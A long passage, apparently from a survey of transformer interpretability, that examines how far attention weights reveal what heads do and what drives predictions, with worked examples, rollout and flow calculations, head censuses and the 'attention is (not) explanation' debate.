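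Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues later extended the method in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) to include normalization and the residual connection, which carries each token's own stream forward. They found that information from other tokens changes the stream less than earlier researchers had assumed. For example, if a head adds a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 50, the stream changes little at that step, even if the head's weight on another token is 1. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) covers both BERT-type and causal models and also includes the MLP, which can strengthen one component of a stream and weaken another.

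### Direction

Length can't distinguish a contribution that builds up a head's output from one that cancels part of it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each contribution points the same way as the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \cdot h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert h_i \rVert}\, \cos\big(f(x_j), h_i\big)$$

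These contribution weights add up to 1 for each query, like attention weights, but some can be negative. Two more lines of code compute them within one head:

```python
o = A @ f
C = A * (o @ f.T) / o.pow(2).sum(-1, keepdim=True)
```

To compare heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the combined output of all heads in the layer in place of $h_i$.

In the cancellation example, "Anna" and "lost" get contribution weights of 0 and "her" gets 1. These weights describe the output correctly but don't predict the effect of removing "Anna". Without the contribution from "Anna", the output changes from (0, 0.6) to (−2, 0.6), a much larger change than removing the contribution from "her" would cause. A contribution weight of zero can mean that a token has no effect or that another token cancels its large effect.

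Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In every head they ranked the tokens by their average contribution to later positions, set the transformed vectors of the highest or lowest ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. With a good ranking, removing the top tokens should hurt prediction much more than removing the bottom ones. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking. Multiplying them by length helped, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. Llama also kept its accuracy on question-answering tests for longer when the researchers used contribution weights to choose which tokens to discard.

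The test ranks tokens by an average over many queries, so it doesn't check whether any individual arc is right. It also excluded attention sinks. In a version that included them, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. The test treats greater damage as the sign of a better ranking, so by that measure these were the tokens the models depended on most. Cunningham and Muça Cirone nevertheless count the collapse against attention weights, because sinks carry no meaning. The advantage they report for contribution weights therefore applies to tokens other than sinks.

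They also measured how much of the variance in Llama's contribution weights each factor explains. With the first token excluded, attention weight alone explained 45%, weight and length together 58%, and weight and direction together 83%. At least for this definition of a contribution, then, a display weighted by length still lacks the more important correction, which is direction. The figures can't show that contribution weight is the right measure, because it is defined as the product of all three factors.

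A contribution's later effect depends on which directions later heads and MLPs read. In the first worked example, let "Anna" contribute (0, 2) and "her" contribute (0.9, 0). A later head whose matrices respond only to the first number receives 0.9 from "her" and nothing from "Anna". For that head, the original thick arc is more informative than contribution weights, which would give "Anna" 0.83 and "her" 0.17 because they compare each contribution with the output rather than with what a later head reads.

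This kind of selective reading is normal. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 numbers and each head's vectors have 64, so a head's query, key and value matrices can each respond to at most 64 independent directions. To learn what a contribution does, a researcher has to follow it to a particular component that reads it, for instance by breaking it down into features as Kamath and colleagues do.

### What the attended position holds

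After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of its own token and what earlier heads wrote there, as in the induction and "Ivory Coast" examples. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that many visualizations treat attention between these mixtures as attention between words. Adding up the attention to one position over several layers has the same problem, since the position may hold a different mixture in each layer.

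One study tested how much of the original word survives by running 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases through BERT. It trained a function to turn the vector at each position back into the original embedding, then checked whether the closest embedding in the same text was the right one. The words remained largely identifiable, though less so in later layers. The study also used gradients to measure how sensitive each vector was to small changes in each input. A position's own token contributed less in deeper layers but usually remained the largest contributor. Most of the remaining contribution came from nearby words.

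The printed word is therefore a reasonable first guess about what a position holds, especially in early layers. But the function only had to pick the right word out of one short text, and a head may not use the information the function recovered. An induction head, for example, matches on the preceding token, even if the position's own word makes up most of the stream.

### Rollout and flow

Since information can reach a position in several steps, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention in higher layers back to the input tokens. Both of their methods begin by averaging a layer's heads into one attention pattern $A$. To account for the residual connection, they assume that half of each new stream comes from the old one:

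$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which assigns each position entirely to itself. The first method, attention rollout, treats these numbers as shares of information. It multiplies the shares along each path from a position back to an input token and adds the products for all such paths, which is the same as multiplying the matrices of successive layers.

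Take the three-token text "Anna lost keys" and two layers with these invented weights:

| Query | Layer 1: Anna, lost, keys | Layer 2: Anna, lost, keys |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, –, – | 1, –, – |
| lost | 0.8, 0.2, – | 0.5, 0.5, – |
| keys | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |

After the residual adjustment, the "keys" row in the second layer becomes 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. In the first layer, "lost" takes 0.40 from "Anna" and 0.60 from itself, and "keys" takes 0.10 from each of the other two and 0.80 from itself. Three paths lead from "keys" back to "Anna":

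- through "Anna" in the middle: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- through "lost": 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16
- through "keys": 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055

The weights for "Anna" add up to 0.265. The same calculation gives 0.295 for "lost" and 0.44 for "keys". The second layer's arcs give "lost" eight times as much weight as "Anna", but after rollout the two are almost equal because much of what "lost" passes on came from "Anna".

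Attention flow, the second method, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and a standard algorithm finds the largest total flow. Here the three paths to "Anna" share no pipes, so the total is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.55. The totals for "lost" and "keys" are 0.50 and 0.55. The three totals don't add up to 1, and they separate the tokens much less clearly than rollout does. Flow is also slow on long texts. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text ten times as long takes 10,000 times as much.

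The main test in "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" used a six-layer model trained to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The test replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. The average rank correlation with these results was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single word, reached 0.69, so the simplest correction was to look at that layer instead. A second test compared the methods with gradients on a small version of BERT that judges whether a text is positive or negative. All three did badly there, with last-layer correlations of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

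Several of rollout's assumptions fail in real models. An attention weight isn't a share of information, as the transformed vectors show, and multiplying the attention matrices leaves out the MLPs. Rollout can't represent cancellation, because none of its numbers are negative. Averaging the heads assumes that every head in the second layer reads whatever any head in the first layer wrote, even in directions that the second-layer head's matrices don't respond to.

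The results also depend on the equal split between attention and the residual connection. If attention supplies only a tenth of each new stream, the results for "keys" in the example become 0.03 for "Anna", 0.09 for "lost" and 0.87 for "keys". The value for "Anna" drops from 90% of the value for "lost" to 38%, although the attention weights are the same. The 2021 results of Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that an equal split often overstates attention's contribution.

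In causal models, rollout also favours early tokens, because they can reach later ones by more paths. If every query in the three-token example spreads its attention evenly in both layers, rollout gives "keys" 0.32 from "Anna" and 0.24 from "lost". Abnar and Zuidema studied only models without a causal mask, but they warn that both methods favour the first tokens in a causal model unless the user corrects for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Attention sinks add to this bias.

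Researchers still use rollout in 2026, though some describe it more cautiously. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result of rollout as a description of how attention connects the inputs, not of how the streams change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies the original formula to image models, notes that rollout is not designed to show which inputs favour a particular answer. The same is true for a language model, where rollout gives the same picture for every word the model might write next because it uses only attention weights.

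### Different weights, same output

Even a single head's output may not determine its weights. Suppose three tokens have transformed vectors of one number each, 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The strongest arcs would go to the middle token in the first drawing and to the outer two in the second, but every later part of the model would receive the same number in both cases.

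Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens generally in long texts. If a head's value vectors have $d_v$ numbers, the weights for one query have to satisfy $d_v$ equations to produce a given output, plus one more because they add up to 1. A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ weights per query. When $n$ is greater than $d_v + 1$, there are more unknowns than equations, so the weights can change without changing the output. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change won't make any of them negative. In BERT, where $d_v$ is 64, the weights are therefore not identifiable from the output for texts of 66 tokens or more.

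How much the weights can change depends on the attention pattern. A weight close to zero can hardly fall, so if a head puts almost all its attention on one token, its weights may be able to change only slightly or not at all. The result matters most for diffuse attention over a long text, for example when a retrieval head spreads its weight over thousands of related words.

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a correction, effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These add up to 0.6 instead of 1, and effective attention can also contain negative numbers. Because each transformed vector here is a single number, the corrected weights are proportional to those vectors, and the correction removes everything that distinguished one choice of tokens from the other.

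In BERT the effect is less extreme. Effective attention was identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. With effective attention, the large share of attention on separators in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the norm-weighted results. However, norm weighting changes the arcs at any text length, while effective attention removes only weight that cancels out completely. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant called efficient attention, which also makes the weights identifiable but keeps them positive and adding up to 1.

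One objection is that the proof considers weights that the head might be unable to produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) notes that Brunner and colleagues analyzed only the step that combines the value vectors and left out the queries and keys. A head can't produce arbitrary weights, because they come from dot products of vectors with few dimensions. When the analysis includes those dot products and the softmax, whether the weights are identifiable depends heavily on the number of dimensions in the key vectors.

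Another reply is that the model computed one particular pattern, and software can read it directly, without inferring it from the output. That pattern also affects what the head would do on a slightly different text. The two sets of weights give the same output for the original three vectors, but not if the middle token's vector changes from 1 to 3 and the weights stay the same. The first set then gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2, and the second gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

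## Whether a head behaves the same way on other texts

A label such as "previous-token head" describes what a head does on texts in general, but a drawing covers one text and may show only one of the head's behaviours. Luger and colleagues conclude from their own and earlier work that a head's behaviour on a broad collection of texts rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. To check a label, a reader needs a written rule that new texts could contradict, and many texts to test it on, including some where the head does little.

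### Choosing texts and writing a rule

The number of passages needed to find an example of a behavior depends on how rare it is. If a head does something in 1% of passages, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no example. A sample of about 300 reduces that chance to 5%.

A head's usual behaviour may not appear in random text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares heads with predictions based on their average behaviour. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, some of the most predictable heads on generic text were function-vector heads, which help the model learn from examples. Generic text alone would not reveal this role, so a sample should also include the kinds of text that the label is meant to cover.

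The strongest examples are the easiest to read, but they may all come from one habit. If a head gives weights of up to 0.95 to one kind of token and up to 0.5 to another, its top 50 passages may show only the stronger habit. HeadVis groups passages by their largest weight, so users can look at weaker ones too. With the model loaded earlier and a list `texts` of passages of similar length, a few lines do the same:

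```python
import random
from collections import defaultdict

bands = defaultdict(list)
for text in texts:
    ids = tok(text, return_tensors="pt")
    A = model(**ids, output_attentions=True).attentions[5][0, 1]
    peak = A[1:, 1:].max().item()          # leaves out the first token
    bands[min(int(peak * 5), 4)].append(text)
sample = {b: random.sample(t, min(10, len(t))) for b, t in bands.items()}
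```

The result is up to ten passages from each of five bands of strength.

A useful rule states which tokens attend where, and how strongly. One example is "At the second piece of a split word, the head gives more than 0.5 of its attention to the first piece. Elsewhere it gives no more than 0.1 to any token except the sink." The reader then counts, on new passages, how many of the predicted arcs appear and how many of the head's strong arcs were predicted. The second count is needed because a rule about years could be right whenever a year appears and still account for only a few of the head's strong arcs.

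Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, automated this procedure. They showed a language model examples of a head's larger weights on simple stories, grouped from weak to strong. The language model then wrote a Python program to predict the head's whole attention pattern from the text alone. They scored the programs on other stories, with $\hat a_{ij}$ standing for the predicted weight:

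$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})} = \frac{m}{2-m}$$

Here $m$ is the average share of a query's attention that the program assigns to the right tokens. The second form follows because every row of weights, real or predicted, adds up to 1.

Programs scored an average of 0.46 on the heads they were written for in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which means they placed roughly 63% and 44% of the attention correctly. When Hayes and colleagues chose the best program for each head from all those written for the same model, the averages rose to 0.61 and 0.67, though the paper's main text gives 0.69 and 0.74. For more than 95% of heads, the best program was one written for a different head. Choosing from hundreds of programs explains part of the improvement, but the low initial scores show that a description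 based on a few examples can fit new text poorly.

A program can score well without describing the interesting part of a head's behaviour. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, a program that always attends to the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, whatever the head does with the other 0.2. Many of the best programs for GPT-2 were of this kind. A reader can avoid the problem by leaving the first token out of both the head's and the program's attention patterns before comparing them.

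### Three unrelated habits in one head

The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that joins the pieces of split words and split years also attends from a newline to the previous newline and computes the width of the current line, with help from character-counting heads in the layer below. Researchers knew about this line-width behavior first. Luger and colleagues noticed the other two behaviors when they looked at the head on general text, and the three together covered most of the examples they saw.

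Tokens that look different can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the head's three apparent behaviors, on years, split words and newlines, might be a single operation. To check this, the researchers collected the token pairs that produced the head's largest outputs and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the query, key and output vectors. PCA finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that the vectors can be plotted. In all three plots, years, split words and newlines formed separate clusters. The researchers had assigned the pairs to these groups using simple rules about the tokens, without using the PCA.

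They use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Vectors can cluster along directions that don't affect the attention score, and behaviors that overlap in the plot may separate along directions it leaves out. Choosing the pairs with the largest outputs also excludes any behavior that produces only small outputs. A more direct test would replace the head with three others, one for each behavior, and check that together they reproduce its output. No one has done this yet for the line-width head.

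When the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly from the last three digits to the "1" only for 1000 to 1986. They had expected it to do so for every year from 1000 to 1999, because all of these years split in the same way. The attention patterns and a breakdown of the scores into features had both fitted that rule. The researchers don't explain the cut-off, and it might differ in another prompt. Someone browsing examples could easily miss it, because a missing arc is harder to notice than an unexpected one.

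A single head can have unrelated behaviors that later layers can still distinguish. Its output can point in many directions, so it can write line width along one and the first half of a word along another, and later components can read the direction they need. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head works alone or other heads share its behaviors.

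### One broad habit or many narrow ones

Earlier research found that another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku selects the answer to multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. None of its strongest examples in general text were multiple-choice questions, which make up only a small part of the data. Its arcs gave only a vague idea of what it was doing, and the PCA plots showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

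Luger and colleagues broke the scores down into features and found the same pattern in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. When the model was about to repeat something from earlier in the text, the head attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

The features involved were different in each case. For example, the feature for an upcoming multiple-choice answer never occurred together with the feature for relevant sentiment. The head may still have one general habit rather than many narrow ones of the same form, because its key matrix turned several features for relevant content into similar vectors, even though they were almost at right angles in the residual stream. When the researchers compared keys in the line-width head, the features closest to a years feature were all about years.

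The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head does one broad thing, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to test, because almost any token can be called relevant once the reader sees that the head attended to it. A useful rule would identify the relevant token before the reader looks at the arcs, and no one has written such a rule for this head.

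Broad heads also appear in translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports some heads tied to a specific relation between words and a few "general-purpose" heads that matter for different relations and language pairs. It suggests that the general-purpose heads write a component useful for several tasks, but leaves the idea for future work.

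### A census of Mistral-7B

In an unreviewed November 2026 preprint, Oskin surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B to estimate how common heads with a single behavior are. He ran the model on 100 stretches of 2,048 tokens from four novels and recorded the attention from 102,400 query positions. He assigned attention to the twelve operations according to where the key was, such as one token back or just after an earlier copy of the current token.

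Sinks took 60% of all attention. Their share was highest in layer 2, at 84%, and lowest in layers 0 and 13, at 35% to 39%. The rest went to these places:

| Where the attention went | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
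| Earlier copies of the current token and the tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |

(Some rows combine several operations. The distant function words belong to none of the twelve.)

Oskin rated each head by the share of its non-sink attention that went to its largest operation. One head was near-pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median share was only 23%.

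These counts depend on how he drew the categories. Suppose a head always spreads its attention evenly over the current token and the 19 before it. Its behaviour is perfectly regular, but the census would divide its attention as follows:

| Current token | Previous token | 2–8 back | 9–16 back | 17–64 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 35% | 40% | 15% |

The head would appear to combine five operations, which is why Oskin found the 191 almost purely local heads only after merging the operations. A smaller change, counting attention to distant function words as a separate operation, raised the number of mixed heads from 18 to 91.

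The categories can also make a head look simpler than it is. Oskin counted all newlines as sinks, along with the first 64 positions of each stretch and any token that received more than 5% of the attention. Under these rules, the line-width head's attention to newlines would count as idle, and its attention between the pieces of a word or year would count as attention to the previous token. The head would then appear to have one behavior instead of three.

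The shares are also averages over many queries. A head that splits its attention evenly between two operations at every token gets the same shares as one that alternates between them, so the averages can't confirm Oskin's claim that every head runs several operations at once.

For 490 heads, the largest share of attention went to distant content words, compared with 214 for the previous token. However, a head that spreads its attention evenly also puts most of it far back in stretches of text this long. Oskin notes that the shares for sinks and distant content depend on stretch length. The texts were all novels, so they were unlikely to reveal heads that specialize in code or multiple-choice questions.

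### How specialized heads can look diffuse

The census seems to contradict the studies that found induction heads and retrieval heads because those studies used texts in which such heads are often useful, such as repeated random blocks. Useful matches are much rarer in a novel, so an induction head does something else at most tokens.

Oskin also measured each head's preference for induction targets by dividing its weight on them by its average weight at the same distance. The ratio was at least 3 in 107 heads, and in 101 of those it grew when more than one token matched. Only 19 heads in the whole model were near-pure or mixed, so at least 88 of these 107 counted as diffuse. Head 0 of layer 18 had a ratio of 21 after a one-token match and 176 after a two-token match. A head can therefore react strongly to one situation and still do other things most of the time.

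Coarser labels may carry over better from one collection of texts to another. Mudarisov and colleagues sorted the heads of their five models by whether the position that most often contributes most to the output is the current token, the sink or neither. The share of heads in each class changed by less than five percentage points between web pages and Wikipedia articles. That is reassuring for such broad classes, but heads in the same class can behave very differently. The test also used only the last position of each text, and both collections consist mostly of ordinary prose.

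### Patterns in models that write code

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) treats attention patterns as images and groups them without choosing categories in advance. The researchers trained a vision model to fill in hidden patches of these images, which each covered 256 tokens and came from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They then ran the code models on ten tasks with Java code and one with random tokens, and used the vision model's representations to cluster each head's patterns.

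Several shapes recurred, including diagonal bands, vertical lines and combinations of the two. Some heads produced squares of various sizes, which Katzy and colleagues believe no one had described before. The squares disappeared when the input was random tokens, so they depend on the text. One diagonal pattern fits a positional head better than the induction head it reminded the researchers of, because its attention was strongest on the last few tokens and a very similar pattern appeared with random tokens, which rarely repeat.

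Most heads of the smallest model had only a few clusters. The middle model had many more heads with a large variety of patterns, but the largest had fewer than the middle one, so there was no steady trend with size. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, states that heads seem to take on more functions as models grow, while Hayes and colleagues suspect the opposite because their programs fitted larger models better. Cluster counts can't settle this because a cluster isn't the same as a behavior. For example, the vision model put similar squares of different sizes into different clusters.

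The clusters contained some information about errors. Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the code model's answer was right, using only the cluster that each head's pattern belonged to. Half the answers were right, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier was 55% to 70% accurate, depending on the task, and did best when the code model had to predict the end of a line.

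They then removed the heads that influenced the classifier most. For each task, they used 1,000 cases that the code model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Removing a few heads raised the number of correct answers by up to 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000 cases. In normal use the gain would probably be smaller, because fewer answers are wrong to begin with. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the same effect would add at most 5.4 percentage points.

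Removing too many of these heads made accuracy collapse. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened at the following points:

| Heads removed | Completing a text string | Ending a line |
|---|---|---|
| Those whose patterns suggested a right answer | 200 | 400 |
| Those whose patterns suggested a wrong answer | 100 | 200 |

Every answer was now wrong, including those that had been right before. Removing random heads led to a more gradual decline. Katzy and colleagues think that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so removing a few heads settles the competition and removing many destroys the last working circuit. They say this needs more research.

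The early gains are also hard to interpret because they occurred whether the removed heads' patterns suggested right or wrong answers. A head whose pattern accompanies errors therefore doesn't necessarily cause them.

### Behaviours spread over several heads

The outputs of a layer's heads add up in the residual stream, so two heads can have a combined effect that neither has alone. In an invented example, two heads attend from "keys" in "Anna lost her keys", preceded by a start marker. For each word, the second head adds the exact opposite of what the first would add, and neither adds anything for the marker.

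| Token | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Anna | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| lost | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

In both drawings the thickest arc goes to "lost", but together the heads copy only from "Anna". Averaging the two patterns wouldn't help, since "lost" would still get an attention weight of 0.6. A reader would have to know which heads belong together and then combine their outputs.

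Luger and colleagues suspect that real models contain behaviours that are hard to interpret in any single head but become clear when several heads are viewed together. They know of no confirmed example in a large language model. The heads that handle line breaks don't qualify because each has an understandable role of its own. A behaviour could also be hidden in the weak arcs of many heads whose strong arcs show something else, and someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss it in every head. The direct-object pattern that appeared in BERT when a display added up a layer's heads is a weak hint of such a behaviour.

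Other suggestive evidence comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), which describes heads that have the same attention pattern on average but quite different patterns on individual sequences. Their combined effect on the result also wasn't the sum of their individual effects. The paper calls the idea that these heads share their work somewhat speculative.

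*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers down into many smaller learned units and finds that about 25% of them are spread across several heads. Each unit writes along only one direction, so the method may split a behaviour such as copying, which needs a different direction for each token it copies, into many units. The share of the model's behaviours that are spread across several heads may therefore differ from 25%.

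In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters as a sum of simple pieces. Their training method favoured sets of pieces where only a few matter for any given input and removing the others does little harm, even in the most damaging combinations. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, including the pieces that make the model attend to the previous token.

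This is good evidence that heads are not always the natural units of a small model. It may not be the example Luger and colleagues want, because attention to the previous token is easy to recognize in a single head. It still affects how to read a drawing, since a head with faint previous-token arcs may be contributing to previous-token attention that is strong across the whole layer.

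## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and gives most of its attention to the word "waste". Someone who presents these weights as an explanation may mean only that the attention layer took information mainly from the position of "waste". They may also mean that "waste" influenced the prediction more than any other word, or that the model classifies reviews by detecting critical words.

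The claim about reading follows from the attention formula, because the layer multiplies the vector at each position by its weight. To support the claim about influence, a researcher has to remove words or alter the weights and see whether the prediction changes. The claim about the model's method needs the most evidence, since models that work in different ways could produce the same weights.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

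The film review comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which started a long debate about the claim of influence. Its main experiments used a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each prediction therefore has only one set of weights, comparable to one row of one head's attention pattern.

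Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights show which words matter, they should agree with other measures of importance. They used gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a word, and deletion, which measures how much the prediction changes without the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that two rankings put 68.5% of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. These are the averages for some of the tasks, with a range where the two classes differ:

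| Task | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and deletion | Model without LSTM: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer, so each vector describes only one word. In the LSTM, the vector at "waste" can contain information from the whole review. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing causes the weak agreement.

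Some of the disagreement may be noise. Most words in a long review hardly affect the prediction, so their order is close to arbitrary, which lowers τ even if the measures agree on the important words. But the same noise should affect the comparison between gradients and deletion, where τ was higher by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might still agree with gradients and deletion on the top few words.

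Next they changed the attention weights in the trained models and kept the word vectors fixed. The model gave the film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. When they shuffled the review's attention weights 100 times, the median change in the score was 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For this review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the score remained 0.01. For many texts, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as two sets of weights can be.

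Suppose, for example, that the LSTM has spread the evidence for a negative verdict over three words, whose vectors contribute 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. The weighted sum is then between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are. If the evidence instead stays with one word, and the vectors contribute 0, 6 and 0, lowering that word's weight from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the sum from 4.8 to 0.6. Hospital notes that point to diabetes seem to resemble the second case, with a few words carrying most of the evidence. On those notes, shuffling the weights changed the predictions considerably, and the search found less extreme alternatives.

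### Removing the positions with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the prediction, whatever those vectors contain. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten classes. Some models had one attention layer over all the words. Others had one layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, and for these they tested only the layer over the sentences.

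Removing the position with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which supports a weak form of the ranking claim. But in the recurrent models that attended to sentences, for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class.

Redundancy could explain part of this result. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it, so removing one has little effect even if the model used them all. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes the same problem for parts of a model. If two components do the same job, both look unimportant when each is removed on its own. A small effect from removing one sentence is therefore weak evidence that its large weight was misleading.

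Serrano and Smith reduced this problem by removing positions in order of attention weight, largest first, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For comparison, they also ranked positions using gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision was to each attention weight. They tested 16 models whose vectors included information from surrounding words or sentences. In every model, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In ten of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer for more than half of the texts.

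The amount of context in the vectors mattered here too. In recurrent models that attended to words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the words had been removed. It changed much sooner in models that mixed each word only with close neighbours, and sooner still in models without mixing, where attention ranked positions about as well as gradients did, or better. Both studies thus found that attention weights are a better guide to important words when each vector still describes mainly its own word.

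### Alternatives that a trained model can produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead inserted their own weights, separately for each text, without checking that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search for adversarial weights could adjust 179 values to match a single output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that it succeeded.

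They first checked whether the models needed attention at all, by training versions that always gave every word the same weight. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
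| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They dropped the last two tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The hockey and baseball posts had also produced the weakest correlations in the original study, so some of the most striking evidence against attention as an explanation came from a model that hardly needed attention.

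Next they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary without any adversary. The weights varied little on short film reviews but a lot on hospital notes without diabetes, so very different adversarial weights are less remarkable in those notes.

To find alternative attention weights that a model can learn, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to copy the original's predictions while keeping its weights as different as possible. On all four remaining tasks, the new models had about the same F1 scores as the originals, although their weights differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. These differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace obtained by inserting weights by hand for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their result should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one true explanation of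 a decision.

In their last test, they took the weights from one model and fixed them in a simpler one that processes each word separately. If the weights identify informative words, they should help the simpler model. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
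| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better in every task with the original model's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that ordinary training directs attention to informative words, but weaker evidence that the LSTM's predictions depend on attention to those words. On long reviews, the adversarial LSTM model matched the original's F1 score of 0.905, even though its weights gave the simpler model only 0.700. The LSTM could evidently predict the label from positions whose own words carried little information about it.

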